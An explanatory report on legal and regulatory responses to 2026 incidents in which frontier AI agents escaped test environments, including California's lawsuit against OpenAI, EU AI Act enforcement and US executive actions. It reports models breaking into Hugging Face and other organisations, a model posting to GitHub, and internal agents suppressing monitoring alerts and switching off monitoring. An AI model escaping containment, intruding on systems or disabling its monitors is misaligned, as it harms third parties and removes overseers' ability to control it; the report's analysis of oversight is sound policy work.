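| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each automated action that Hugging Face recorded | 17,000 | $85 million |
| Each person who received a misleading assurance, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The first figure is trivial for OpenAI. It is also unreliable, because the 80 cases are the company's own count of times it lost control. IBTimes UK points out that they are not confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta has described them as incidents of the same kind. Even $85 million would be only about 0.01% of OpenAI's value of roughly $800 billion.

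The third row is hypothetical, but California courts have counted violations in a similar way. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Most of the violations were individual pieces of marketing. To get a comparable sum from OpenAI, Bonta would have to show that the company's assurances about testing reached large numbers of people, and a judge could still set the amount per violation far below the maximum.

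If a penalty were split equally, the Foundation would pay half. Bonta supervises that charity on behalf of its beneficiaries, so a large fine would reduce assets he has a duty to protect.

He has also asked for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls unlawful. Since 2024 a state law has expressly allowed the attorney general to seek this in unfair competition cases. Disgorgement can deter better than a fixed penalty because it grows with the gain from breaking the law. If unsafe testing let OpenAI release a model a month early and earn an extra $500 million, full disgorgement would take all of that gain, while a $400,000 penalty would take less than 0.1% of it.

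But OpenAI earns nothing from experimental models while it is testing them. Bonta would have to show how much of a later product's profit came from the shortcuts, and OpenAI could answer that careful testing would have led to the same product a little later. OpenAI has also long spent more than it earns, so it could argue that it has no profit to give up.

An injunction does not depend on any of these sums. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. If a judge ordered this and OpenAI ran a prohibited test anyway, it would be in contempt of court. The order could also apply to a model months before its release, when fines for publishing a false safety report would not help.

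Bonta might be able to get a preliminary injunction before trial, though he has apparently not yet asked for one. When a government seeks a preliminary injunction under a statute that provides for one, and shows that it will probably win, a California court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Private plaintiffs don't get this presumption. The defendant can rebut it by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. The injunction would also be difficult to draft, because "test safely" is too vague for a judge to enforce and a detailed list of controls could be out of date within months.

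### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer had identified. He also said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)).

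He is right that other developers have this problem too. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many of them rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions telling the models how to behave. This makes OpenAI's practices look less unusual, but a company does not normally escape liability by showing that its competitors were also careless. A prosecutor may also sue one offender before the rest, and it is reasonable to start with the company whose models broke into another business.

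The fairness complaint is stronger as a policy argument. OpenAI itself supplied the figure of 80 and named its own models as the attackers. If the developer that discloses most becomes the first defendant, others may disclose less. Bonta could reduce this effect by being at least as tough on companies that hid similar incidents, but he would first have to learn of those incidents.

California also has a financial reason to go easy on OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, that money helped turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that the 2025 agreement, with its promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state,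 did not make him unwilling to confront the company.

No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. On 22 November Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). The case could take years unless the two sides settle.

### Who else has sued, and what they must show

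Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Florida Attorney General's Office asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices it objects to within Florida and to end what the office calls a public nuisance. It also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Executives usually don't have to pay their company's fines, so a personal judgment might worry them more than a much larger one against the company.

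By November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT, the Associated Press reported. They allege that it gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity by a user who later carried out a mass shooting at a school.

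The American states have little trouble with standing, because their consumer protection statutes authorise the attorney general to sue in the public interest. They can also point to people who say ChatGPT hurt them or their families. But these suits concern a product on sale, so winning them could make OpenAI change how ChatGPT talks to teenagers without affecting how the company contains an experimental model.

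In September, Bonta and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general also wrote to Congress, urging it to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. They didn't need standing to send the letter, and Congress was free to ignore it. In Austin's terms, they expressed a wish, although each of them could issue a command by suing under their own state's laws.

Four nonprofits have asked for much more than any of the states. On 12 November, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same San Francisco court. They want an injunction against further development of the most advanced models, and their only claim is under the Unfair Competition Law.

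Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the defendants. The nonprofits quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The warning helps protect Anthropic against shareholder suits, but the nonprofits use it to argue that the company knows its business is intolerably dangerous.

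Standing is a serious obstacle for private plaintiffs. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. Fear that AI will kill everyone does not meet that test. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff time and other resources to counter a practice that threatened its mission. Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

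A group that teaches schools about online safety, for example, would have a fair argument for standing if it had to abandon a planned course and spend 200 paid hours helping schools respond to rogue AI agents, but a poor one if its staff had spent those hours preparing to sue. The nonprofits must also connect their costs to each defendant. That will be easier to do with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models have caused publicly known incidents, than with Meta.

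Even with standing, the nonprofits are unlikely to get everything they want. Judges tend to match an injunction to the wrong they have found, and stopping an industry is a far bigger step than ordering one company to secure its tests. The nonprofits' case could still be useful without an outright win, because it could continue if Bonta settled with OpenAI on easy terms, and it includes developers he has not sued.

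Hugging Face has the simplest case for standing, since OpenAI's models broke into its systems and it had to pay to respond. It has apparently chosen to investigate the attack with OpenAI instead of suing. A company may have many reasons not to sue a larger firm in its own industry, so the public cannot count on the direct victim to enforce a safety commitment.

### What changed OpenAI's conduct before any ruling

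Axios reported that OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026, stopping some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It had also suspended internal work on Astra. In a second, broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. No court or regulator is known to have ordered either pause, and OpenAI presented both as its own decisions. It is not publicly known whether its Safety and Security Committee asked for them.

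OpenAI resumed training without live internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that its strongest models now continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe. OpenAI reviews each model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

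Bonta's formal investigation could not have prompted the August pause, which came about two weeks earlier, and his lawsuit could not have prompted either pause, because both had ended before he sued. He may have served the subpoena just as the second pause was ending. His office had been in contact with OpenAI since July, so the company knew that a suit was possible, but there is no sign that he threatened to sue unless it stopped training.

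The July staff letter and the public argument that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation, less than two weeks before the second pause, also added to the pressure on OpenAI and made a pause easier to announce. But OpenAI paused on 20 September in particular because of the research model's access to the internet.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Agents that can take over its internal systems could damage its research or expose its secrets. The day before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That suggests the company would sometimes stop a model without an outside order.

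But if Bonta is right, self-interest was not enough earlier in the summer. OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks, and its models entered Australian government sites in June without any known pause in training. By August, a company outside OpenAI's control had detected an attack and published what it found. That exposure probably made a difference, but the Hugging Face attack was also more serious than what came before, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. OpenAI's emails and meeting notes from July and August might help answer that, and Bonta can now ask a judge to make the company hand them over.

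The prospect of a lawsuit could have mattered more for the controls that OpenAI kept after the pauses. A judge may refuse an injunction if the defendant has already fixed the problem and is unlikely to repeat it, so a company that expects a suit has good reason to fix problems early and publicise the fixes. OpenAI's improvements were incomplete. In early October it reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and Bonta cites this in his complaint.

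The controls OpenAI has described overlap with the monitoring and secure testing he wants the court to require. If these controls work, an injunction might change little at first. But OpenAI has relaxed its published commitments before, and it can now relax these controls whenever it decides they cost too much or slow it down too much. Under an injunction, it would have to persuade a judge first.

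## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models

The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, can, without going to court first, fine a frontier developer or demand that it take a model off the European market. It gained these powers on 2 August 2026, when its AI Office began enforcing the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. A developer that objects to a fine has to challenge it afterwards. In California, by contrast, the attorney general has to persuade a judge before OpenAI pays anything. By 5 December the Commission had put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and was reportedly preparing formal investigations of both.

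### What the AI Act requires

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes cyber offence, loss of control and help with biological weapons among the risks.

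A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main run starts. The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before its release. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it cannot avoid the heavier duties by citing its safeguards.

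The EU's duties are vaguer than the standards developers write for themselves under SB 53, but a company cannot weaken the EU's duties by amending a document. The Commission writes that measures against systemic risk should be "effective, adequate, and proportionate", so the advocacy group ARI's complaint that no law requires adequate precautions fits American law better than European law. Someone still has to decide which measures are adequate for a given model, such as one that can hack into a bank. The Commission's guidelines give its interpretation of the act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

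### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that gives companies one way to meet these duties, and the Commission endorsed it as adequate in 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that companies following this chapter may continue to develop or use a model only if they have determined its systemic risks are acceptable. According to the European Commission, they also file their safety framework and a report on each model with the AI Office. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly for this purpose.

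*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Signing the code does not change a company's legal duties. The main benefit is that the Commission will judge a signatory mostly by whether it follows the code, and may reduce a fine because of commitments the company has carried out. A company that does not sign has to show that it complies in some other way, for instance by comparing its precautions with each of those in the code. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that such a company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

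Signatories can withdraw from the code at any time, but a company that withdraws still has to obey the act. Withdrawing would also attract the regulator's attention when the company wanted less of it. The Commission can give the code "general validity" throughout the EU, which would reduce the difference between signing and not signing.

### From questions to fines

The AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

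If talks with a developer fail, Article 91 of the act lets the Commission request the developer's safety documents and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the possible fines. If the developer gave an incomplete answer, as Bonta says OpenAI did to him, the Commission could fine it directly, up to the same maximum as for breaking one of the act's safety duties.

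The AI Office can then test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can do this only if the company's information was not enough to judge compliance or if the model may pose a systemic risk in the EU. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can ask for the source code. This would let it check a developer's claims without relying on the developer's own results. No American regulator in the earlier cases could demand such a check under SB 53.

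Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a developer comply with its documentation and copyright duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. In Austin's terms the request is a command, because a developer that refuses faces a fine.

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the Commission a general power to demand compliance, but the provision does not mention Article 55, which contains the heavier safety duties. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk only after testing the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawing a model, a harsher measure, states no such condition. The Commission might use the threat of withdrawal to obtain precautions without testing, but a court could well decide that it should have tested the model first.

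A developer can also settle by offering, during talks with the AI Office, to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may then make the offer binding and close the matter, and the developer could no longer cancel its promise alone. OpenAI made a similar bargain with two attorneys general in 2025, when it needed their consent to a restructuring, but the Commission does not have to wait for a company to need its consent.

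Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with turnover above €500 million. Doubling Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 gives $32.6 billion for the year, and 3% of that is about $0.98 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The act uses turnover from the financial year before the decision, so the limit for a fine imposed in 2027 would depend on Anthropic's actual 2026 revenue, which may well be more than twice the first half's.

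This is nearly 1,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. In the earlier example, a developer could gain $31.5 million in sales by skipping a week of required testing. Skipping the test would no longer be worthwhile if the developer faced about a 3% chance of the maximum EU fine, or about a 32% chance of a fine one-tenth that size.

The Commission can fine a developer only if it shows that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Before deciding, it must share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

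### The first inquiries

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their summer hacking incidents before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI's incident was the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that a testing partner, Irregular, had left the supposedly simulated environment connected to the internet, and that the models got in through simple weaknesses such as poor passwords.

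Three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Most of the questions covered topics other than rogue agents. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on copyright and training data, for companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and another on security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release.

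The Commission titled its letters "Simple request for information". That title could mislead, because a company can decline to answer some simple requests about AI products, but Article 91 requires developers of general-purpose models to provide the information the Commission requests. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler represents such companies and had found the AI Office very cooperative before August.

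Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called a meeting of the act's Scientific Panel on 9 October about the escaped agents, citing losses of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On the panel's advice, the AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek reports that the office received their replies on 24 November.

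On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

It is unclear why the plan covers only these two developers. They may have had the most serious incidents, but they were also the first to tell the Commission, so the investigations could discourage disclosure in the same way as California's lawsuit.

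### Whether the act covers tests before release

The companies have an obvious defence because the agents escaped during tests. Article 2(8) of the act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Some lawyers conclude that the act did not yet apply when the agents escaped. The act's definition of a general-purpose model supports their conclusion because it excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

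A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission would not apply the rules to the test itself, but that the act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. The policy is sensible, but the act's wording gives it little support. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke in.

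The Commission's guidelines give it a better argument. They count a model's life from its main training run and expect the developer to assess risks from then on. They also treat everything the developer later builds from that run as the same model. If a company releases a model in Europe in May, trains it further and tests the improved version in July, then on the Commission's view the test concerns a model already on the market, so the exemption does not cover it.

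The companies have a stronger argument when a model is wholly new. They can argue that a developer's duties cover the whole of development but begin only when it offers the model in Europe, so it has no duties for a model it never offers there. The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore depend on which models escaped, when they went on sale and what training they shared. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack alongside an unreleased model, and the act may treat the two differently.

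The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions". An agent that reaches a live website is operating in the real world, but the clause was presumably meant for deliberate real-world trials, and both companies thought their tests were sealed.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would then focus on whether the company had prepared properly rather than on what the agents did. Article 2(8) would still be an obstacle unless the model was already on the market.

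Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, considers it an open question whether the act covers models that staff use before release or that a company never releases. Pistillo thinks the exemption probably ends when a company uses a system internally. The act covers a system supplied for the company's "own use in the Union", so it might apply if employees in an EU office used an unreleased system to write software or review contracts. But another exemption applies to systems built and used solely for scientific research. The question is urgent because a developer could use its most capable model for months to help build the next one without the public seeing either.

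### Which incidents developers must report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Unlike SB 53, Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the reporting duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as cyberattacks or a model copying its own parameters out of the company's control. A developer clearly has to report the theft of its model. It is less clear whether it has to report an attack by its model on someone else, because the breach happens on the victim's computers. The Commission would probably count this as a breach related to the model, since it links the duty to reducing systemic risk as well as to protecting the model. A company could argue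 that the sentence covers only the company's own security.

Other incidents count if they lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms the act lists for AI systems, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaking into a company and reading its files may cause none of these. The Commission's separate draft guidance on incidents does not deal with general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The Commission published a reporting form for those models in November 2025. The form covers what to write in a report, so it is of limited help to a company that is unsure whether it must report.

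OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission on their best-known incidents, whether or not the law required it. But in the autumn the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, which suggests that the companies had not given it a full count.

### Whether the Commission can make developers comply

The act applies to any developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever the developer has its headquarters, so the Commission's power over American developers comes from their wish to sell there. A developer could avoid the act by leaving the EU market, but a fine alone would rarely make that worthwhile. If a company made a fifth of its sales in Europe, the maximum fine would equal 15% of one year's European sales, while leaving would cost it all of those sales every year.

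Holding back a single model is much cheaper. If a new model would raise a developer's annual revenue of $32.6 billion by 5%, and a fifth of the extra sales came from Europe, keeping it out of Europe for three months would cost about $82 million. A company that doubted its safety assessment might choose that over risking a fine of nearly $1 billion. Europeans would gain little protection, because the model would be on sale elsewhere and an agent that escaped in California could still reach a hospital in Lyon. An order to withdraw a model from the EU would give little protection for the same reason.

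Europe also depends on these companies for some of its own defence. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* reports that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. If the Commission drives such models away, European defenders could be left with worse tools than their attackers.

According to that report, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Anthropic alone has more than 100 times as many employees. The Commission can also draw on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and on the Scientific Panel's 60 independent experts, who can formally warn it about a model. With their help, the Commission is better informed than a state attorney general's office is likely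 to be, but it probably still can't test every major release in the weeks before it ships.

Outsiders can help the Commission to some extent. Anyone who works with a developer, including a contractor, can report a violation anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. That is a much wider group than the safety staff whom SB 53 protects. But the public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Businesses that build on a model have their own channel, but they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on. A watchdog like the Midas Project can write to the Commission but cannot file a formal complaint.

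Pressure from the US government may be a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the lack of staff. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission does not always give way, since it fined Google despite earlier criticism from Washington. But both planned investigations concern American companies, and the Commission, unlike a court, has to negotiate with the US over trade and security.

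Some researchers and campaigners wrote a letter urging the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

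So far the Commission has obtained documents and answers, and its rules helped prompt OpenAI to write a new framework. No public evidence connects the Commission to OpenAI's pauses in training or to any delayed release. The proceedings Bloomberg described could change that, even without a fine, if OpenAI or Anthropic offered to secure its test environments and the Commission made the offer binding.

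## What the US executive can compel through pledges, contracts and release decisions

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to hold back the public launch of a new model, and OpenAI agreed, although no law required it to. The United States has no law like the EU's AI Act. The president and his departments rely on developers' promises, contracts with developers, and powers over exports and military purchasing that Congress granted for other purposes. They have used these to delay releases in which no state attorney general or European official is known to have intervened. The Pentagon has also used its purchasing powers to press Anthropic to abandon limits the company had set partly for safety reasons.

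### Pledges from 2023 to 2025

President Biden's White House collected the first pledges in July 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and publish reports on significant new models, among other things. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The pledges were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and they included no penalty for breaking them.

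Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) measured compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used a rubric based on the eight commitments to score what each of the 16 companies had made public. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The researchers scored only what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that it never described would also get zero. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. The low score is therefore weak evidence that thieves could have taken the weights, and better evidence that the White House had accepted a promise without arranging for anyone to check it.

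The 16 companies that made the Seoul pledges in 2024 had until the next summit, in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. They also said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. Google called this early version experimental, though it was open to the public. It published a short report about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. That August, 60 British legislators signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Neither the British nor the American government penalized the company, and the administration that had obtained the 2023 pledges was no longer in office.

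### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump obtained a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made pledges in 2023, did not sign.

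Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to get into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it again. An independent board committee will receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

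The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the companies and agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives two deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have had its board committee meet to review compliance.

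A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The first deadline, for hiring an auditor, is at least easy to check. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, so one company could open its systems to a demanding evaluator while another met the same deadline with a much shallower review.

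The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could still use other laws against a company that lied about its compliance, and investors could sue over false statements if the company were listed. But a company that openly admitted missing the deadline would not have deceived anyone, so they would have no deception claim against it.

The accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The administration's AI task force has 120 days from early October to report on the risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its report is therefore due at about the beginning of February, just after the second deadline. By then, the task force will know whether the companies met the easiest parts of their promise.

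### A voluntary review that is hard to refuse

The White House had already set up a different voluntary scheme, which companies have found much harder to ignore. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the president now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access to it and when the public can have it. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and fiercely critical of Trump, but much of its evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements.

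On 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Under it, the government would examine models before their public release if the developers agreed. The order said it did not authorise a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a model of the same class that Anthropic had put on general sale that week. Anthropic had to withdraw public access.

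Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. US rules can also treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. A developer with millions of users cannot easily check everyone's nationality, which is probably why Americans lost access to the product too. The ban was temporary, and Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model to the public by November.

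On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. OpenAI said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. In early August officials reportedly finished the framework for such reviews, but they declined to publish it.

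OpenAI's limited release is unusually clear evidence that an outside party changed a developer's conduct. When a release is delayed, researchers normally have to guess what the company would have done otherwise, but OpenAI described its original plan, said who had asked it to change, and carried out the plan once that party agreed. Like the soldiers' polite "prayer" in Austin's example, the request was hard to refuse, because two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a developer's newest product.

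OpenAI gave up about 12 days of general sales by complying, but it avoided a formal order of uncertain length and stayed on good terms with an administration that was buying its models for classified military work. The public does not know what officials tested in those 12 days or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result. The episode therefore shows that the government can delay a release, but not that the delay made the model safer or made OpenAI keep any of its own promises.

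The government has a reasonable case for reviewing such models before release. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a few weeks' notice lets power grid operators and banks repair some of them before attackers get the same tool. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had told the government about newly found weaknesses in cryptography before announcing them, and the task force was able to reassure the public that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Congress had also passed no law that the government could have used instead.

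The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the secrecy and to the lack of any check on the president. Under unpublished rules, officials could give one political party's staff early access to a model before an election and refuse the other's, or delay one company's release while approving that of a rival in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell. The group wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional power to overrule the decision.

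Companies would currently find it difficult to go to court. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency, although a company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution. A company that agrees to an informal request has no order to challenge. OpenAI could hardly have sued over a delay it had accepted, and the delay would have ended before a judge could consider the case.

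### The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop two limits

In another dispute, the government objected to a developer's caution. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person deciding to.

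The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, sets out the undisputed facts of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

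On 24 February 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other federal agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

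Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers.

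The lost contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026. The ban on dealing with defence contractors was a far greater threat, because many large American companies do some work for the military. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

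Anthropic kept its two limits anyway. But the Pentagon had already gotten most of the other limits removed, and it found another supplier in OpenAI, which announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because each statute sends challenges to a different court. The outcomes differed as well.

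| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Statute | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Reason for the Pentagon's action | To punish public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
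| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Pentagon may exclude Claude |

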